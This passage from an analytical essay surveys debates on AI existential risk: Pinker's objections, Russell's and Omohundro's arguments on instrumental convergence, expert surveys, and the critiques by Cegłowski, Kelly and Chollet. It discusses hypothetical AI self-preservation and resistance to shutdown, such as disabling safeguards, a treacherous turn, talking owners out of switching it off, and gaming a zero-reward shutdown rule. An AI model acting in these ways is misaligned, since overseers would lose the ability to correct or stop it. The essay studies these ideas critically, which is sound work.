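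He then gave practical reasons not to worry. He argued that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", so people had a long time to plan. Engineers would build in safeguards with the common sense they apply to table saws, space heaters and cars. Progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", and people would learn from each small step while they were still in control.

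Pinker also mentioned the danger of side effects. Some people worried, he wrote, that an AI would be so good at one of its programmed goals, "like commandeering energy", that it would trample on others, "like human safety". He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. Neither example matched the argument he was answering. Omohundro's point was that nobody has to program a machine to commandeer energy, because energy helps with whatever else it is doing. Advocates also feared that designers would not know how to make human safety one of the machine's goals, whereas Pinker's example assumed that it already was one.

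Pinker next considered whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards, and asked, "Why would it want to?" Omohundro had answered in 2008 that the chess robot can't play chess while it is off. Pinker's own answer was that fear of such a machine projects male psychology onto it. He remarked that few tech prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. His practical defense depends on this answer. The guard on a table saw works because the saw never tries to get around it. If a machine had a reason to get around its guards, people would have to notice its attempts while it was still bad at them, and slow progress would then matter much more than Pinker's remarks about despots.

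The essay also considers a human villain who releases an army of robots. Pinker pointed out that such a person would need a thirst for mass murder, technical brilliance, a loyal and competent team, and a great deal of luck, so the combined probability is very small. This calculation is sensible for villains, but Russell had written two months earlier that better decision-making was the mainstream aim of a field spending billions of dollars a year, and achieving it didn't depend on a lone villain working in secret.

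Advocates usually corrected Pinker about domination but did not address what he said about table saws. Muehlhauser could not have done so, because he wrote before the essay came out. His reply does show that he and Pinker agreed about timing as well as goals. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom would put more weight on later years than these scientists did.

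Both Pinker and Muehlhauser thought that very capable machines were probably decades away. Pinker concluded that there was no need to worry yet, while Muehlhauser concluded that work should start at once, because he expected making them safe to take several decades and to be harder than managing climate change. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to make a very capable machine safe. Neither argued the point at length. Pinker used household appliances as examples, and Muehlhauser said only that the problem looked extremely hard.

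### *Enlightenment Now*

Pinker returned to the subject in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *We're told to fear robots*, the version of the passage published in Popular Science, compares fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He wrote that a designed AI "could just as easily think like shmoos", cartoon creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Bostrom would accept this as a claim about what is possible. But if designers could produce a conqueror as easily as a shmoo, people would have good reason to ask how designers will make sure they get the shmoo.

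By this time Pinker knew about the value alignment problem, in which a machine carries out a badly chosen goal and ignores everything else people want. He listed the standard examples, including paper clips, dopamine drips, people in jars and tiny smiley faces, and called them self-refuting. He argued that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". An advocate would answer the second point as Bensinger answered Loosemore, by saying the machine understands perfectly well but has a different goal.

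Pinker then wrote that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with his claim a page or so earlier that goals are extraneous to intelligence. An intelligent machine can balance the goals it has, but skill at balancing them will not add the goal of keeping people alive if nobody has given it that goal. Pinker could reply that engineers will naturally include it, and they may, but then safety would come from the engineers rather than from the machine's intelligence.

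Pinker supported his confidence in engineers by quoting Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges that don't fall down, since they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this to describe how AI would develop. In 2014 Russell had used a similar comparison, that every modern fusion project includes containment, to argue that AI researchers needed to change the goals of their field. Both men wanted safety to be an ordinary part of the work, but Pinker wrote as if it already was.

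Pinker also wrote in the book that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but Goertzel had been running one for about ten years.

In *A detailed critique of one section*, Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, accused Pinker of misrepresenting ideas and misquoting sources in one section of the book's chapter on existential threats. Torres treats Pinker's account of misaligned superintelligence as one of a "small village of straw men", according to *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a forum post that recommended the critique. The poster admitted not having read Pinker's book, much as Muehlhauser had suspected the Edge commenters of not having read Bostrom's.

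Pinker set out his practical defense most fully in a 2019 chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He separated the fear that AI will enslave us on purpose from the fear that it will harm us by accident, and answered both by pointing to institutions. Western societies in 1900 tolerated very high numbers of deaths from accidents in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then studied the accidents and changed their rules and designs, and death rates fell by more than 95 percent. He thought tech prophets wrote as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers would suddenly hand control of the world to untested machines.

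That history is good evidence that societies can make dangerous technology safe, but they learned how from accidents that killed people. This method works when accidents are frequent, small and easy to recognize, and when the survivors can apply the lesson. A machine preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn would cause no small accidents. If AIs instead misbehave early and clumsily, Pinker's institutions could learn from those failures.

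### Pinker and Russell in 2020

In June 2020, Pinker and Russell discussed their disagreement on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. Pinker called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. He also finally addressed the argument that a machine would protect itself to achieve its goal.

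Pinker thought it was fallacious to argue that an intelligent system must, by definition, maximize its own survival "at all costs". He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that nobody would buy it if it whined when its battery ran low. He also gave the example of a bee, which dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect its colony and not itself.

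The bee fits Bostrom's account rather well, because an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up whenever dying serves its goal better. Bostrom had said that a machine with copies elsewhere would lose little by being shut down. Pinker had refuted the claim that every intelligent system values survival above everything. Omohundro and Bostrom never made that claim, though Muehlhauser's "almost any possible goal function" had come closer to it. The iPhone is a better example for Pinker. It has no plans that a fall into the toilet could spoil, and Karnofsky had asked in 2012 why more capable software should be any different. In his remark about buyers, Pinker adds that companies have a reason not to sell machines that resist their owners, at least in ways the owners can see.

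Russell accused Pinker of knocking down "one straw man after another" and said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who feared a will to dominate. Pinker objected that one of his examples, an AI that gives people tumors to find a cure for cancer, came from Russell's own book. He also noted that Russell had just compared AI and people to people and chimpanzees, and to American and Iraqi generals. Both comparisons involve rivals, so listeners understandably think the argument is about rivalry when advocates use them.

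Most of the argument was about whether real machines would have a single goal. Pinker said that even stupid machines have more than one. A car's designers want it to travel quickly, but they also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought only an idiot would give an AI one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, so engineers hardly needed a warning against it.

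Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". A machine given a thousand weighted goals can add up the weighted scores for each possible future. This gives it a single ranking of futures, just as having one goal would, and it will sacrifice anything its goals leave out. Russell thought any list of goals would leave things out. No list of human values mentions the color of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

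This argument shows that adding goals isn't enough by itself to make a machine safe. It doesn't show that a long list of goals is as dangerous as a short one, and Russell conceded that adding to the list reduces the risk. Pinker's car is also safe because engineers tested it and fixed what went wrong, which has little to do with its list of goals. Russell answered that a machine more powerful than humanity would be much harder to test. Intel had run billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic, and testing a superintelligence would mean simulating everything it could do in the world.

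Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to predict how to outwit everyone. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which the AI's plans work flawlessly. But a machine can be dangerous without perfect foresight, just as a chess program can beat a person without calculating to the end of the game. It only has to predict better than the people opposing it, who face the same complicated world.

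Pinker and Russell also argued about how small a risk deserves attention. Pinker said that multiplying a tiny probability by the loss of all future generations could justify spending money to guard against toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed such gerbils, it would be fair to ask whether this was a good idea.

Russell then sounded much like Pinker when he said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought people would probably get early warnings and would either learn to make the machines safe or put strict limits on them. But he thought this would happen only if people described the possible failures in advance, as nuclear engineers do, and he compared refusing to discuss them to the conduct of the party officials at Chernobyl. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps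 "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he still thought that stories about the end of the species were not a normal part of engineering.

### The argument from evolution and the off switch

None of these replies refutes Pinker's argument from evolution. He argues that natural selection, being competitive, gave humans a desire to beat rivals along with the intelligence to do it, but that AI lacks this desire because engineers design it. Yann LeCun made a similar argument in the following years. The argument is sound for domination for its own sake, but like Pinker's 2014 comment, it does not cover domination as a means to other goals.

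A recent essay on the website Human Progress discusses HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The writer correctly presents instrumental convergence as an argument that needs no malice or emotion, only "a thin layer of means–end reasoning", but argues that it depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal keeps its goals from one situation to the next because its ancestors had to stay alive to do nearly everything that helped them reproduce. A chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate.

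The chess engine's plans, like Deep Blue's, contain only chess moves, whereas Omohundro's robot makes plans that cover everything that happens in the room, including someone's hand on the switch. Whether AI will resemble the engine or the robot depends on what people build. The writer accepts this, and advises designers to build systems whose goals always apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. Omohundro also expected his drives only where designers took no precautions, so he and the writer agree that precautions are necessary, though the writer thinks they will be fairly easy to take.

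One suggestion is to tell the machine that any resistance to shutdown will set its reward to zero. This may not work on a machine that tries to get as much total reward as it can. Suppose someone moves to switch it off before it has earned any reward. It ends with zero if it obeys or if it resists and fails, but it may earn a great deal if it resists and nobody notices. The rule therefore gives it no reason to obey. A large penalty would work better, but designers would still have to define resistance and detect it. A machine that talked its owners out of wanting to switch it off might not count as resisting.

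The writer also discusses people who use the argument from evolution to reach the opposite conclusion. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks accepts that natural selection produces selfishness, and argues that competition among AI companies is already a form of natural selection, so it will tend to produce selfish AI. The writer, who had answered Hendrycks in a paper with Simon Friederich, thinks the process is more like breeding dogs, since companies keep the systems that are friendly and obedient. That comparison seems right for traits customers can see. The writer agrees that selection without human control would be dangerous, and would probably ban AIs that can replicate themselves.

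The essay also includes a later version of Pinker's joke about women, which says we already know of a highly advanced intelligence that didn't turn into a ruthless conqueror: "They're called women". In a footnote, the writer admits that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. This is a large admission, because the advocates' argument requires only a machine that won't let people switch it off or change its goals. By the writer's own account, someone can fit that description without any wish to dominate.

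### What happened to slow progress

Pinker's practical defense relied on AI developing slowly, and he continued to expect this for several years. In June 2022 he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He admitted that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, but he doubted that larger versions would stop making silly mistakes. He also noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them; within a year, people were using its successors for both.

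In that exchange, Pinker mainly argued that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson asked him to imagine a program that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that science has to wait for experiments, which happen in real time, and that Einstein was not exceptional outside his best subjects. A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which are easy to imagine but will never exist. Aaronson asked whether a tool that did everything important better than people would still be just a tool.

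In the first round, Pinker again warned against imagining that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Some advocates guessed from this that he had never come across instrumental convergence, but he had described it and rejected it, for poor reasons, on the podcast two years before. Pinker, in turn, wrongly treated his critics as if they believed robots would become despots.

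In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped write the forecast "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because, he said, debates reward zingers. He maintained that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, including the one about paper clips. Alexander (2026) reviewed Pinker's past statements about AI in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2023 Pinker had observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and had doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander answered that each generation of AI had overcome the failures of the one before, and that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

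Alexander is right about the forecasts. Progress has not been slow, and companies found the economic motive that Pinker thought they would lack. Pinker had mocked experts for always predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, but counted from 2015, that range is 2030 to 2040, which no longer looks too soon. People have had much less time to plan than he or Muehlhauser expected.

The other half of Pinker's defense has held up better. He said that people would learn from incremental versions, and they have been able to, because companies tested, released and corrected a series of models. Alexander himself describes the progress as one GPT after another. Fast progress leaves less time to learn from each model, but it still differs from the single leap that Pinker thought advocates were assuming. Whether his comparison with table saws holds now depends on what people have learned and whether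 engineers can act on it before the next model arrives.

In November 2026 Pinker wrote in a long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, that Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points", though both agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Four days after the reply, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

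Pinker had opened his reply with a passage from "AI 2027" as an example of what he found hard to believe. In it, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment", not out of a lust for domination.

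## Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell on what experts believed, 2016

Pinker and Muehlhauser both thought human-level AI was probably decades away, but they disagreed about whether anyone should worry yet. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked his colleagues a question about dates. He reported their answers in MIT Technology Review on September 20, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

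### One question to 193 fellows

Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Etzioni wanted answers from the fellows of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. Those elected as fellows have usually made major contributions for at least ten years.

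*Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) answered. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

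Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that measure 92.5 percent of the fellows agreed with him. In the comments he printed, one fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never", and another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. BioEdge ran a news item about the article titled *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* and gave the answer as "Not much", although nobody had asked the fellows about malign superintelligence.

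### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's article counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would probably have been counted among them too, since he thought the experts in his own survey had given too little weight to late dates. He had also written in *Superintelligence* that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book".

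This objection is enough to refute the headline, though some of Dafoe and Russell's other claims were less precise. They said that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked leading researchers about the consequences, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had replied, and an effect can be bad on balance without threatening humanity. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, although the fellows had said only that they expected it.

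Etzioni answered on November 2. He apologized for printing the comparison with Trump and said he had already apologized to Bostrom, who had accepted. He was glad they all agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His only comment on the arguments was that they differed on many details and that "time will tell". He did not respond to the objection that his data were about dates.

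### Dates in place of goals

In a 2014 essay, Etzioni had argued that the popular dystopian view of AI equates intelligence with autonomy, because it assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals. Pinker had said much the same, and the same reply applies, since Bostrom's pi machine never creates a final goal of its own. In 1994, Etzioni and Daniel Weld had published a paper on how a software agent could carry out its orders without causing harm. That is a modest version of the problem Russell worried about, so Etzioni was better prepared than most critics to discuss it.

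Goals and intelligence hardly came up in the 2016 exchange. Dafoe and Russell spent most of their reply on the survey. They explained only in the last paragraph that the danger comes from "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives" and does not require a machine to become conscious or malevolent.

The arrival date matters for deciding when to start work, but it has little bearing on whether the machines will be dangerous. If superintelligence arrives in 2050 and making it safe takes ten years, people can wait until 2040 to start, but if it takes forty, they needed to start in 2010. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away. Etzioni could not conclude "no threat yet" from a late date without arguing that the work would be quick or that nobody could usefully begin it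 so early. He came close to this position when he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. Defending it would have led him and Russell to discuss how hard it is to give a machine the right goals.

### Lists of experts

Etzioni's subtitle promised the opinion of "the people who should really know". Dafoe and Russell objected to his poll, then listed eminent people who had pointed to the risks: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Other writers had already been appealing to expert opinion for some time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) begins its case with "Let's start with expert opinion", then cites a survey of the most-cited AI scientists. When the writer Ramez Naam listed researchers who were not worried, Scott Alexander replied with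 his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, although he warned that "dueling lists of luminaries" gave a misleading idea of the disagreement.

Experts could also contradict one another without anyone noticing. Etzioni and Brooks helped write a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, which held that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Three quarters of the fellows in Etzioni's poll had just said they expected superintelligence to arrive. Russell later said the report's claim was surprising to hear from AI researchers.

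A researcher's opinion of Bostrom's argument is more informative if the researcher is familiar with it. Neither a poll about when advanced AI will arrive nor a list of famous names can show whether researchers are familiar with the argument.

### Surveys that put the argument to researchers

When Dafoe replied to Etzioni, he had already helped to run a better survey. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in May and June 2016, months before Etzioni's article, but the results came out only the following year, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The researchers contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They showed some of the respondents an excerpt from Russell's 2014 comment on Edge, then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" They also asked how valuable it was to work on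 the problem today and how hard it was, compared with other problems in AI.

Grace and her collaborators repeated the questions twice. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported the first repeat, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the second. The second, in October 2023, covered six publication venues instead of two.

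| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | – |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | – |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | – |
| A very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | – |
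| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

A dash marks the 2023 shares that Grace and colleagues gave only in a chart. The comparison with 2016 is a little rough because the fourth answer appears in the 2017 paper as "an important problem", without "very".

In 2016, 70 percent of the researchers thought that Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Dafoe and Russell were right that many of their colleagues saw a real problem, and Etzioni was right that most did not consider it urgent. Asking the researchers about dates could not have shown both results. By 2022, the share who thought the work less valuable had fallen to 40 percent.

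These respondents had the argument in front of them, so their answers are better evidence than a reaction to headlines about killer robots. But the excerpt made several claims at once: that a machine's objective may not match human values, that the machine will seek to survive and gain resources, and that optimizing an incomplete objective can push whatever it leaves out to extremes. Anyone who has watched a program exploit a badly written objective will recognize the last claim. A respondent could call the problem very important for that reason alone and still doubt that machines will seek power.

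Answers to another question in the 2023 survey suggest that many researchers did separate these claims. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. Of those who answered, 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Researchers were more willing to accept that machines would pursue a goal in ways nobody intended than to accept the instrumental convergence that critics and advocates had been arguing about.

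The same survey asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 44 percent answered "to a large extent" and another 11 percent "almost entirely". Yet 54 percent of those asked about Russell's argument called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Each question went to a random part of the sample, so we can't tell how many individuals held both views. The first question may also have made respondents think of the general public's concerns, as Grace and colleagues suggested. Still, a researcher could dismiss worries about AI as confused and then find Russell's version reasonable.

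People's answers about AI risk depend heavily on how they are asked. Grace and colleagues cited an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI, and found "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. But a researcher could name another worry first and still think Russell's argument is sound.

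Researchers' forecasts of dates also deserve less trust than Etzioni gave them. In 2016 Grace's respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, by 2061. By 2023 that date had moved to 2047, and nearly all of the change came in a single year, since respondents in 2022 still gave 2060. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are weak evidence that superintelligence is more than 25 years off.

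### How many experts know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a fellow of the ERA program in Cambridge, England, asked experts what they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

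Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" the concept, which understates the familiarity his data show. The alignment problem was better known, with 33 percent having at most heard of it. Experts don't know every term in their own field, and 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

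Even so, the finding matters because instrumental convergence is the step that Pinker left out in 2014 and that Baumeister and Pagel never mentioned. If most AI researchers don't know it by name nine years after Etzioni's poll, we may learn little about that step from a general statement that "experts" reject the case for AI risk.

But people can know an idea without knowing what advocates call it. Although few of Field's respondents were familiar with the term, 51 percent agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. The statement was poorly worded, because Omohundro and Russell argued that a machine would protect itself to finish its task, and someone who accepted their reasoning might well deny that any drive emerges spontaneously. Someone who expected machines to acquire an animal's will to live could also agree with the statement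 while completely misunderstanding the argument.

Field found that experts who knew the safety literature worried more. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals or drives, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample, many of whom Field recruited through his own fellowship, were both worried and familiar with the literature.

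Field also tested his explanation more directly with an experiment. He randomly assigned each participant to read one of four passages, then asked about their beliefs again. One passage was Russell's comment from Edge, and another was a news story that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but opinions shifted only slightly after any of the readings, and Field could not rule out chance. If skeptics hadn't heard the argument, reading it should have moved some of them. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for a proper discussion.

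### Forecasters who talked it through

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, arranged a much longer discussion in 2023 and published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, questioned one another and looked for the points on which their disagreement depended.

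The two groups' estimates barely moved toward each other. The concerned group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, roughly the abilities Omohundro's chess robot would need. They expected that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

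Misunderstanding explains little of that gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Much of the disagreement was about the pace of change and which side had the burden of proof. Skeptics thought human extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, while the concerned group thought building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being.

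The twenty-two volunteers showed that two groups can understand each other's case and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. But people who agree to weeks of discussion are not typical of those who argue about AI in magazines, and most of the skeptics were not AI researchers.

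## Cegłowski, Kelly and Chollet on what intelligence is, 2016–2017

When Etzioni asked his colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, he quoted Bostrom's definition without disputing it. Between October 2016 and the end of 2017, three critics from the technology world disputed the concept itself: Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer; Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired; and François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a software library for building neural networks. All three thought advocates pictured intelligence as a quantity that engineers could increase while a machine's goals stayed the same. Some of their objections, if correct, would remove the danger, while others would only delay it.

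### Complex minds and simple goals

In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), given at a web conference in Zagreb, Cegłowski parodied Bostrom's argument with a robot that tells jokes. Over a weekend it rewrites itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and on Monday its makers die laughing, as does everyone else. The robot doesn't care whether people live, because its only goal is to be funny. This is a fair parody, since the robot has no ill will. But Cegłowski also described the paper clip machine as becoming "sentient", which Bostrom's argument does not require.

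Cegłowski's main objection to the orthogonality thesis was that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He thought a paper clip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing on a paper clip forum. Goertzel had similarly felt that a highly intelligent mind was unlikely to have "stupid" goals.

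Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He asked readers to imagine a machine that scores plans only by how many paper clips they are expected to produce. It would choose building a factory over writing poetry, even if a person could argue eloquently for the poetry. Gray also pointed to corporations, which plan in very complicated ways to maximize one simple number. Corporations are an awkward example because the people who run them have motives of their own and sometimes put them ahead of profit.

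Cegłowski claimed only that complex motives were likely, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so both could be right. But complex motives would protect people only if they included concern for people, because a machine that valued poetry, prime numbers and symmetrical buildings would still have uses for the land and electricity that people need.

Cegłowski raises a better objection with the example of a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but smoke and play World of Warcraft. If a brilliant person can be that unambitious, perhaps a brilliant machine would not try to improve itself or gather resources. Gray agreed that people aren't maximizers, and was hopeful that this meant engineers could build machines for limited tasks. But he expected companies to build ambitious ones, because there is little profit in a system that only plays World of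 Warcraft. He added that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". That is true when the goal is written as a formula, but developers don't write a neural network's goal that way when they train it, so we can infer little from this about what training will produce.

### Squirrels, chimpanzees and coin flips

Kelly (2017) objected to the idea of a scale of intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult*, a Wired essay titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium. He wrote that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because thinking consists of many different abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, each better than us at some things and worse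 at others.

Russell agreed that intelligence has many dimensions and that comparing the intelligence of a Go program with that of a search engine is meaningless. But he argued that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters, and that it could be dangerous even if it didn't. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, including for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's argument it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

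The example works because people's power over chimpanzees did not come from remembering digits. Häggström later used a definition that fits Kelly's picture, in which an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves along at least one dimension without getting worse along any other. By this definition nobody can rank a squirrel against a person, but a machine can still become more intelligent than it was. Kelly also argued that a mind that does everything can't match specialists at their own jobs. But a general machine would only have to do better than people, and it could use a calculator for arithmetic, as people do.

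Kelly thought advocates assumed that intelligence could grow without limit, and replied that nothing else in the physical world is infinite. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic, pointed out that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite. Kelly more usefully asked whether human beings might already be near the maximum. If we are, no machine could greatly exceed us and there would be no superintelligence to fear. But he offered no evidence that we are, and Cegłowski thought there was no reason to believe it. Cegłowski observed that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, although motorcycles can, because evolution has no direct path to building one.

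In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages Yudkowsky quoted, Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

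Yudkowsky explained with coin flips why the theorem matters so little. Suppose you treat every possible sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row you must still give heads a 50 percent chance, because a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. You can never learn anything. A formula called Laplace's rule of succession does better in a world where coins have stable biases. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

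(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2),

which is five sixths after four heads and no tails. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but it will never notice that a coin is repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails. A person will. The person's way of predicting is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than always giving heads a 73 percent chance.

The no free lunch theorem averages over every possible world, including patternless ones where learning is useless, so it doesn't limit how well a machine could learn in ours. Chollet also argued that human intelligence is specialized in being human, much as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them to.

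### Hawking's cat and Australia's emus

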